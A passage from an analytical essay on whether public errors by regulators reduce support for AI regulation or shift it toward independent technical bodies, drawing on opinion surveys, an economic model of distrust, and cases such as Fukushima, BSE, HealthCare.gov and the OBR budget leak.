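The top row is negative because people who trust one institution tend to trust others. Those who trusted governments on AI usually trusted AI companies too (a correlation of 0.68), and people who trust the companies see less reason to slow them down. The wording may have strengthened this pattern, because someone who dislikes AI could give every "part" of it a low rating, including governments.

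The index gives a larger positive figure than the single question, probably because two of its three questions are about power and effectiveness. A citizen can believe that governments are able to enforce rules on AI but not trust them to do it honestly. That belief plausibly goes with support for regulation, since few people want rules that nobody can enforce. Bullock and colleagues describe the index as a proxy for competence and warn that it may be a weaker measure of trust in general.

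This makes the index more relevant to a competence failure than Lundgren and Tallberg's question about confidence in government generally. The studies also measured different outcomes. Two of the three American questions about slowing AI mentioned "government regulation", while the seven-country question mentioned only regulation. So the two studies may not contradict each other. Believing that the government can do the job may affect support for strict measures that it would have to enforce, and have much less effect on support for the general idea that AI needs rules.

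The relevant rows of the table depend on whether an error also changes views of AI companies and AI products. If it lowers only trust in the regulator, the adjusted figures are the better guide. If an error lowered trust in government by half a standard deviation, support for slowing AI would fall by about 0.12 standard deviations on the index, or 0.05 on the single question. If the error involved a faulty AI tool and also lowered trust in AI products by 0.2 standard deviations, the loss of trust in products would by itself raise support by about 0.07. Overall, support would then fall by 0.04 on the index and rise by 0.03 on the single question.

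This calculation treats correlations as causal, which they may not be, and the survey covered 1,099 people in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Still, it shows how an error by an AI regulator could leave support for AI regulation almost unchanged even if people reacted to the error.

### Why distrust might increase the demand for rules

Some economists think distrust makes people want more regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) tries to explain why people in countries with bad governments so often ask for more government intervention.

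In their mathematical model, families bring up their children to be either civic or uncivic. As adults, people do routine work, which harms nobody, or start a business. A business adds between 0 and 1 unit of output, or half a unit on average. But an uncivic owner also harms everyone else, for instance by polluting or selling dangerous goods, at an expected cost of *e*, which is greater than a half. If a share *u* of the population is uncivic and anyone may start a business, society gains on balance only when

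u × e < 0.5

If *e* is 1, for example, free entry is worthwhile as long as fewer than half of people are uncivic. Above that level, the community prefers to restrict business, even though it knows uncivic officials will take bribes, because it fears uncivic business owners more.

In the model, people's beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling. If people expect honest neighbours and light regulation, they find it worthwhile to raise civic-minded children, which makes the expectation come true. Distrust and heavy regulation persist in the same way, because civic habits aren't worthwhile for people who expect heavy regulation and corruption.

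Aghion and colleagues found several patterns that fit the model. Across several dozen countries, distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps required to open a business legally. People who distrusted others were also more likely to think competition is harmful and to want the government to take more responsibility. In a 2006 survey of 28 formerly communist countries, they were four percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy to a market one, twice the effect of being unemployed. People who distrusted the government or the courts were also more likely to prefer a planned economy, even though the government would run it.

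The researchers also looked at former communist countries, where the state withdrew from the economy. During the 1990s, the share of people there who thought competition harmful rose by 29 percentage points, and the share who preferred government to private ownership of business rose by 35. On the researchers' theory, deregulation had freed businesses that people distrusted, so people wanted the state to control them again. But incomes had also collapsed in many of these countries, which could have had the same effect. And the link between distrust and regulation did not hold among poor countries analyzed separately.

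AI developers are reasonably similar to the uncivic entrepreneur. If people think AI companies would release dangerous models whenever doing so was profitable, they may want the companies regulated even by an agency that has just publicly failed.

### Distrust of companies and distrust of regulators

This theory is hard to apply to a regulator's error because the error mainly lowers trust in the regulator. People who distrust companies have a reason to want rules, but they also have a reason to doubt the rules will work if they distrust the enforcers. In the adjusted American results, trust in companies and trust in government had opposite effects on support for slowing AI development (-0.27 and +0.23, respectively).

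The evidence from the formerly communist countries does not overcome this difficulty. People who distrust the government tend to distrust companies as well. Lundgren and Tallberg found a correlation of 0.44 between the two kinds of trust in the seven countries they studied. So the people who distrusted their government and preferred a planned economy may have wanted planning because they distrusted business. Some may also have disliked the new government because they missed the old system.

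A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of distrust can offset each other. Suppose a citizen judges regulation by the harm that AI would cause without it, multiplied by the share of that harm the regulator prevents, minus the cost of the rules. All these figures are invented:

| What the citizen believes | Harm without rules | Share prevented | Cost of rules | Net value of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
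| Before the error | 10 | 60% | 2 | 4 |
| The regulator is weaker than it seemed | 10 | 30% | 2 | 1 |
| The regulator is weaker and AI is more dangerous | 20 | 30% | 2 | 4 |
| The regulator prevents almost nothing | 10 | 10% | 2 | -1 |

If the regulator seems half as effective as before, this citizen values regulation less but still wants it. If the same event also doubles the harm the citizen expects from AI, the citizen values regulation as much as before. The citizen stops wanting regulation only if the regulator seems nearly useless.

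The effect on support therefore depends on the type of error. False references in a policy document are evidence that officials were careless and, if a chatbot invented them, weaker evidence that AI is unreliable. An under-regulation error, such as clearing a model that then shuts down a hospital's computers, is evidence that both the regulator and the developer failed, and it might well increase demand for rules. An over-regulation error makes the rules look more burdensome without giving people a new reason to fear AI companies. So over-regulation errors would probably reduce support for the regime most, even though people in Denmark trusted a financial regulator about equally whether it was accused of over-regulation or under-regulation.

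The theory also concerns corrupt officials, while a competence failure reveals unskilled ones. A corrupt inspector may still deter some bad businesses, because they would have to pay bribes. An inspector who cannot tell a dangerous AI model from a safe one does not selectively deter developers of dangerous models. People who want regulation from officials they think are dishonest might not want it from officials they think are incapable, and Aghion and colleagues did not distinguish between these two kinds of distrust.

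### Low confidence alongside a wish for more rules

Polls suggest that many Americans have little confidence in the government but still want it to do more about AI. For *Americans and AI 2026*, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026). About 67% answered "not too much" or none, up from 62% in 2024. A slightly smaller share, 59%, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

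In a University of Pennsylvania survey from spring 2026, nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (Weingarten, 2026, *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows*). Pew found a similar balance in 2024, when 58% said the government had "not gone far enough" in regulating AI and 21% said it had "gone too far" (RealClearPolling, *To AI or Not To AI?*).

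The share of Americans who lacked confidence in 2026 and the share who wanted more regulation add up to about 130%. At least three in ten Americans must therefore have been in both groups, unless opinion shifted a great deal between February and May. This overlap is evidence against any version of premise 3a in which people who lose confidence in the regulator stop supporting regulation.

Lower trust could still reduce support for regulation without eliminating it, because the same people might want even more regulation if they trusted regulators more. The question about "too little" regulation could easily miss a partial loss of support. The US has few federal rules on AI, so someone whose support had halved could still answer "too little."

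Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on the latest poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control and protecting workers as "extremely" or "very" important goals for the US government. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The closest figures on confidence are that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and that few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

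Party loyalty explains a good deal of the confidence that people express. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives these shares of people with little or no confidence:

| Lack confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
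| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. The share of Democrats without confidence in the government rose by 20 points. The share of all adults without confidence rose far less, because Republicans became more confident. By March 2025, a separate Pew survey had found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI, according to The Next Web.

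This change is a rough test of premise 3a. If confidence in the government strongly affected support for regulation, Democrats' support should have fallen noticeably. A majority of them still said in May 2026 that the government was doing too little. But the University of Pennsylvania figures come from a single survey, so Democratic support may have fallen from a higher level. Democrats may also expect to win the next election and support rules that they hope a different president will enforce. A regulator's reputation for incompetence, however, might outlast a change of president.

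### Rules, powers, budgets and agencies

All these polls asked about regulation in general, but a person who thinks AI needs rules may still oppose a particular rule, a new power for the regulator, a larger budget, or the agency itself. In December 2025, a poll for Fox News found that eight in ten American voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI. They disagreed about who should oversee it, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A voter who loses trust in one of these can switch to another without becoming less cautious about AI.

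Suppose the agency in the earlier example, which wrongly blocked a model for pharmacists, is also asking parliament for 20 more testers and the power to recall models already on sale. The error directly concerns the agency's ability, so support for the agency itself is the most likely to fall. The Dutch, Danish and American experiments on other regulators and health agencies all suggest this.

The recall power is the next most likely to lose support, because the error shows how the agency might misuse it. Australians' support for a compulsory census after the failed census night suggests that powers people are used to may be less likely to lose support. A new AI regulator asking for a new power would not have that advantage.

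A visible failure could raise or lower the agency's budget. Some people will conclude that the agency needs money for better staff, and others that it would waste the money. Most voters don't know what a regulator spends, so the budget depends mainly on politicians.

The belief that AI needs rules at all is the least likely to change. Few people hold it because they admire a particular agency, and in the seven-country survey it depended much more on how risky respondents thought AI was. An error would probably have little effect on this belief unless it was one of a series or convinced people that no regulator could understand the technology.

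An experiment could test this order by telling half of its participants about the wrongly blocked model, then asking everyone separately about the agency, the recall power, the budget and AI regulation in general. The last question would require by far the most participants. In the earlier invented example, an error reduced support for the regime by only about a twentieth of a point. If answers varied as much as those Lundgren and Tallberg collected, researchers would need about 13,500 people in each half of the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. They would need about 170 in each half to have the same chance of detecting a half-point fall in support for the agency.

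## Whether failures lead to independent technical bodies

Most Americans lack confidence in their government to regulate AI, yet most also want it to do more. Giving part of the job to someone else could satisfy both views. According to premise 3b, people who stop accepting a regulator's authority shift their support to an independent technical body. No one appears to have tested this directly. Such a test would tell half of a sample about an AI regulator's error, then ask everyone whether a ministry, a court, the companies, an independent body or nobody should test AI models.

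Governments have sometimes set up new bodies after a regulator failed. Making such a body independent protects it from people with an interest in its findings, so independence is a good remedy when the failure came from a conflict of interest. It does little about incompetence unless the new body also hires better staff.

### What independence consists of

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a convenient example because a 2011 law sets out much of its independence. The OBR forecasts the economy and the public finances, and judges whether the government is likely to meet its borrowing and debt targets. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, used to make these forecasts. In *The OBR*, a paper for the Resolution Foundation think tank, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) note a common view that the Treasury had worked backwards from the results it wanted.

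The Treasury chooses the three people who run the OBR, but it can't appoint or dismiss any of them without the consent of the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs. George Osborne, the chancellor who introduced this veto, wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body", according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The committee can use the veto to stop the Treasury from installing a friendly chair, but can't use it to stop the Treasury from leaving the post empty. After the OBR's chair resigned in December 2025, the Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor.

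The OBR is less independent in its funding. It negotiates its budget within the Treasury's allocation, so the ministry whose plans it checks also influences what it can spend. Curtice and colleagues would prefer Parliament to set the budget. According to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), the government has promised it the same amount of cash for the two years after 2025-26. This protects the OBR from a sudden cut but not from inflation.

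A body also needs enough experts of its own. The OBR relies on analysts across government to produce its forecasts. Its counterparts in Belgium and the Netherlands also make official forecasts, but the Belgian body has twice as many staff as the OBR and the Dutch body has about three times as many. An AI testing body with too few engineers might have to borrow some from the companies it tests, and some of its own engineers might hope to work for those companies later.

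An independent body does little for the public if a minister can keep its findings secret. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) chooses most of its own work, publishes its reports and has a legal right to any government information it reasonably needs. A body that tests AI would need a similar right to examine companies' models, because developers could otherwise show it only the ones they expected to pass.

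The OBR cannot stop a budget, however bad its forecast. It publishes its findings and leaves politicians and voters to act on them. American aviation divides the work in the same way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the safety rules and can reject the board's recommendations. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could freely criticise the department, including its aviation regulator.

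A separate AI testing body would have the same strength and weakness. It could reveal that the regulator had approved a dangerous model, a mistake the regulator might prefer not to notice, but it could not take the model off the market.

### Four failures that led to new institutions

When a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A commission that parliament had set up reported in 2012 that the agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off the plant's electricity. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, but also found that the regulators lacked expertise.

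That September, Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority, led by five commissioners whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. New rules restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. These changes dealt with the conflict of interest but not the lack of skill, which Japan addressed by merging an organisation of nuclear engineers into the authority in 2014. Two years later, a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency praised the authority's independence but told it to attract more experienced staff and improve its inspections.

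In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". The agriculture ministry was responsible for both food safety and the farming industry, so many people assumed that it had put farmers first. In April 2000 the government transferred responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which had its own board and the right to publish its advice to ministers.

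Six months later, a public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips found that the government had reassured the public too much about BSE because it was afraid of causing a panic, and that officials had been slow to introduce some safeguards and poor at enforcing them. It also found that the government had not lied and that the ministry had not had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Ministers had chosen the new agency as a remedy for a conflict of interest before they knew how far that was the problem. The EU followed in 2002 with the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks and leaves decisions to the European Commission and the member states.

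HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, is the clearest case of incompetence. Only six people managed to enrol on the day it opened, 1 October 2013. The officials in charge had little experience of running such a large software project, and dozens of contractors had built parts that did not work well together. A small team of engineers, some of them from technology companies, helped repair the site within months. In August 2014 the White House created the US Digital Service to bring more people like them into government.

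The Digital Service was a technical body but not an independent one. It was part of the Executive Office of the President, so President Trump was able to rename it the US DOGE Service and give it a new mission by executive order in January 2025.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large sums back from them. An algorithm that helped select applications for checks treated people without Dutch citizenship as a higher risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Two years later, the Dutch Data Protection Authority opened a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. This gave a new task to an existing regulator, which was already independent when the tax authority was pursuing the parents and had not prevented the scandal.

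| Failure | Main fault | New institution | Time between them | Independent of ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | Conflict of interest, and some lack of skill | Nuclear Regulation Authority | 18 months | Largely |
| BSE | Too much reassurance, slow and weak safeguards | Food Standards Agency | 4 years | Largely |
| HealthCare.gov | Lack of skill | US Digital Service | 10 months | No |
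| Childcare benefits | Discrimination, a harsh law, ignored warnings | Department for algorithms | 2 years from the government's resignation | Yes, but within an existing body |

Premise 3b fits these cases only loosely. Japan and Britain created independent bodies after people suspected a conflict of interest. When the fault was plainly a lack of skill, the American government hired skilled people and kept them under the president's control. If governments respond to AI errors in the same way, false references in a policy document should lead to better staff and more checks, while evidence that a regulator had gone easy on a developer should lead to an independent body. Four cases are too few to establish this pattern, and they show what politicians chose, which may not be what the public wanted.

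### Failures that led only to a review

Cases where a failure led to a new technical body are easy to find because people who write about a new institution usually explain where it came from. Far fewer historians write about failures that led only to a review and resignations. Anyone who starts from the new bodies and works backwards will therefore overestimate how often failures produce them.

Suppose that 100 regulators have a serious public failure in some decade, and five of these failures lead to a new independent body. Another 1,000 regulators have no such failure, but five of them also lose some of their work to a new independent body, perhaps because a party had promised one. A historian who studied only the ten new bodies would find that half of them followed a failure, but would not see that 95% of failures led to no new body. Failures would still matter a great deal in this example,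 since they raised the chance of a new body from 0.5% to 5%.

Nobody has collected figures on how often competence failures lead to independent technical bodies. None of the failures at the Dutch financial regulator, the Australian statistics bureau, England's exam regulator or South Africa's communications department led to a permanent one. They led to critical reports, parliamentary hearings and, in South Africa, an unpaid panel. These cases are in the literature for reasons other than how they ended, so they are a fairer sample than the four in the table, though just as small.

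The FDA also kept responsibility for drug safety after the controversy over the painkiller Vioxx. Two American senators, Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd, proposed a separate centre within the agency to monitor drugs already on sale, so that the officials who had approved a drug would not also have to decide whether they had been wrong. In 2007, Congress instead gave the FDA more power to require further studies and new warnings.

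A more recent case is the UK's Office for National Statistics, where problems with important figures, including those from the Labour Force Survey, emerged in 2023. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026), MPs blamed a toxic culture at the top. They also criticised the board of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the office, for failing to act when the problems appeared. The response has been an inquiry, new leaders and internal reform. Moving the work to another independent body would have made little sense, since the authority is already independent of ministers.

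### Whether independence protects legitimacy

A government might still prefer an independent body if the public forgave its mistakes more easily than a ministry's. The Dutch experiment by Rimkutė and Mazepus used EFSA, one of the bodies created after BSE. All the participants read about EFSA, so the experiment cannot show whether a ministry would have scored lower. But it does show that an independent agency can lose legitimacy too, since a bad reputation lowered EFSA's score by at least a full point on a seven-point scale.

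When participants who had read the bad news also read about EFSA's scientists and methods, the agency recovered about three quarters of what it had lost. The same description added less than half as much when the agency's reputation was good. An AI body with a damaged reputation might therefore gain more from showing how it tests models than one with a good reputation would.

However, this may not work after a competence failure. The bad reputation described in the experiment did not cover technical skill, so participants had no particular reason to doubt that EFSA's scientists were competent. People who had just read that an AI tester mixed up its results might not believe a paragraph about its rigorous methods.

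Independence could also help by keeping party politics away from an agency. In the United States, the president's party affects how people judge even a scientific decision. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, studied this effect with 5,566 Democrats. Under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had defended the spraying of citrus trees with antibiotics, on the same scientific evidence. The researchers could therefore show about four fifths of the participants the same arguments and truthfully attribute them to the EPA under either president.

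Of those who read about Biden's EPA, 28.6% wanted the spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1% of those who read about Trump's. The Trump group also trusted the EPA's scientific evaluation less and gave more of a one-dollar bonus to a group campaigning against the spraying (39.4%, compared with 34.3%). Naming the EPA instead of referring only to "the relevant regulatory agency" made no difference, so the effect was not due to feelings about the EPA in particular.

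Neither president's EPA was very persuasive. In an earlier version of the paper, Burnitt and colleagues report that 46.9% of a control group wanted the spraying to stay legal. This group had read about the spraying but not about its possible risks or the EPA's arguments. Hearing about the risks and then the agency's reassurance lowered support by 18 points, even when participants probably preferred the president. The president's party accounted for another 7.5 points.

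These results suggest that distance from the president would be valuable, but they don't show that formal independence provides it. The researchers also analysed American television news from 2009 to 2024. When a programme mentioned a regulation by an ordinary executive agency, it named the president's administration within the same 15 seconds in 40% of cases. For legally independent agencies, the figure was 34%. Viewers who mostly hear about an independent agency alongside the president may not realise it is independent.

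The experiment included no Republicans, and no participant read about an error. Democrats may also have had reasons beyond party loyalty to think that Trump's EPA would be too kind to farmers. Still, half the country might similarly doubt an American AI testing body's results because of who was president, however careful the tests were.

### Whether ministers can pass on the blame

Politicians may also like independent bodies because, if a body outside the government makes the decisions, ministers can blame it when something goes wrong. Political scientists call this blame-shifting, and research on a Danish railway company suggests that the more autonomous an agency is, the more blame ministers can shift to it.

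Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues (2025), in *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany*, tested whether blame-shifting works on voters. After the banking crisis of 2010 to 2012, EU governments put an EU authority in charge of supervising the largest banks. In the summer of 2024, the researchers showed 1,724 adults in Germany pairs of invented political parties and asked which they supported more. A computer varied whether each party was in government, whether taxpayers had just paid to rescue a bank, how far the EU or the national government supervised banks, and several other features. If blame-shifting works, a governing party should lose less support after a rescue when the EU supervised the banks.

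A rescue reduced support for governing parties under both national and EU supervision. The loss was slightly larger under EU supervision, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Sadeh and colleagues describe the effect as worse under the EU, but their average results don't support that claim. They also put the loss at 12 to 18% of support, apparently because they read the raw coefficients of their statistical model as percentages. Converted into probabilities, the coefficients imply a loss of roughly five percentage points under national supervision and seven or eight under the EU.

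Some groups, including older people and those who considered themselves upper class, seemed to punish a governing party more when the EU was in charge. Those two differences passed only a lenient statistical test, and with so many groups compared, a few such results are likely to appear by chance. The main result did not depend on whether participants knew that Germany's own financial regulator is independent of the government.

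Germany's national regulator is already formally independent, so the experiment doesn't quite compare a dependent supervisor with an independent one. It also measured support for parties, not trust in the supervisor, so it can't show whether voters blamed the EU authority as well. But a government that hands AI testing to an expert body may still be blamed if a model that passed then causes a disaster, because voters can hold ministers responsible for choosing the body.

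### A mistake by an independent forecaster

On 26 November 2025 the OBR made its own public mistake by exposing its forecast too early. The forecast reveals the contents of the government's budget, so it has to stay secret until the chancellor has finished speaking in Parliament. That morning, a web developer uploaded it to what everyone involved believed was a private part of the OBR's website. But anyone who guessed the address could open the document, and the address followed the same pattern as the March forecast's.

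According to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) report *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), someone had been trying the document's web address since the previous afternoon, almost certainly with an automated program. The first download came at 11.35 am, and Reuters was reporting its figures six minutes later, well before the chancellor's speech. An earlier investigation had counted 43 early downloads. The NCSC obtained fuller records from the company that hosted the website and found at least 24,701. It also found 16 early downloads of the March forecast, but could not check earlier years because the records no longer existed.

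This was an obvious competence failure. The OBR had not used "common and fairly basic protections" such as passwords, according to Civil Service World's *OBR chair Richard Hughes quits over Budget-document bungle*. The NCSC found no sign that anyone had leaked the document on purpose. The mistake revealed nothing about the OBR's ability to forecast, just as the failure of Australia's online census revealed little about the country's statisticians.

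Independence may even have contributed to the failure. The OBR ran its website outside the government's network, apparently to keep its distance from the Treasury, as the MP Charlie Maynard noted in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 3rd December 2025* (2025). It therefore had to maintain its own systems, with few staff for a wide range of duties. The remedy made it a little more dependent on the government. On the NCSC's advice, the OBR now publishes its forecasts on the government's website, and in March 2026 the Treasury did so on its behalf. A small AI testing institute that had to store developers' secrets would face the same choice between maintaining its own systems and relying on the government's.

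PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation* reports that the investigators called the episode the worst failure in the OBR's history and had no doubt that it had done "heavy damage" to the organisation's reputation. The chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week. Simon Hoare, who chairs another parliamentary committee, asked whether it was time to disband the OBR and let the Treasury do the work. That shift would be the opposite of what premise 3b predicts after a ministry's error, but the logic is similar, since a failure by one kind of body makes the other kind more attractive to some people.

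The economics commentator Chris Giles was among the critics who had complained about the OBR long before the leak. He objected that unelected officials in effect set taxes. After the leak, The Week quoted him as saying, "The minimum we require in return is competence." For people who already doubted that the OBR should have so much influence, its skill had been the main justification, and a careless mistake weakened it. Bodies whose power rests on expertise are especially open to this argument, and an AI testing institute would be one of them.

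The OBR nevertheless kept its role. Curtice and colleagues responded to the error by asking for more money for the OBR and a chief executive to run it day to day, so that its economists could concentrate on forecasts. They argue that fiscal rules with an independent watchdog save the UK £37–55 billion a year in interest, though this estimate applies findings from other countries to British debt and doesn't isolate the OBR's contribution. A House of Lords committee strongly supported the OBR in April 2026. That September, MPs rejected calls for fundamental changes to its position or independence, according to the Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026).

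All of these supporters are insiders, and the Treasury Committee has a legal role in protecting the OBR's independence. They also had 15 years of forecasts to judge it by. Nobody seems to have measured what the wider public thought of the OBR before and after the leak. YouGov's *The OBR was set up to be an independent authority*, a poll from March 2015, found that 37% of people trusted the OBR to produce accurate and independent figures and 37% did not. The poll is far too old to be a baseline for 2025, but it shows that a body can be legally independent for years without convincing most of the public.

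### Who should test AI

In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security, about seven in ten US adults said independent experts should carry out safety tests on AI. Far fewer chose the government or AI companies.

This result supports only half of premise 3b, because it shows that many people favour independent testing but not that a regulator's error led them to. The poll took place a year before South Africa withdrew its AI policy, when no comparable blunder by an AI regulator was in the American news. The wording may have raised support, since "independent" and "experts" are both flattering words. An independent expert could also be a professor or a private laboratory, so people who want one to test models may not want to pay for a new public body.

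Newer surveys have mostly not offered an independent technical body as an option. Neither the seven-country survey nor the December 2025 Fox News poll included one. A blunder may not make more people want such a body, since no source gained trust from another's error in the experiments on health agencies.

People who have proposed independent bodies for AI usually give reasons other than visible failures by regulators. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested that governments should license private regulators to oversee AI firms, because governments lack the speed and technical knowledge to do it alone. In 2022 the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues called for outside auditors with protected access to AI systems, because companies can otherwise decide who examines their products and what those auditors see. Senators Richard Blumenthal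 and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license powerful models in 2023. Blumenthal had argued that Congress acted too late to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

None of these proposals began with an error by an AI regulator, and hardly any such regulators existed at the time. The closest example is South Africa's review panel, which did follow an error but is not independent of the minister.

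These reasons call for different designs. If the worry is that companies control the tests of their own products, the tester has to be independent of the companies. A government laboratory would meet that requirement, but a private tester might not if developers could choose and pay it. Critics blamed that arrangement for the lenient ratings that credit rating agencies gave to risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis. If the worry is that officials don't understand AI, the priority is to hire people who do. The UK AI Security Institute has attracted researchers with salaries well above ordinary civil service pay, although it is part of a government department.
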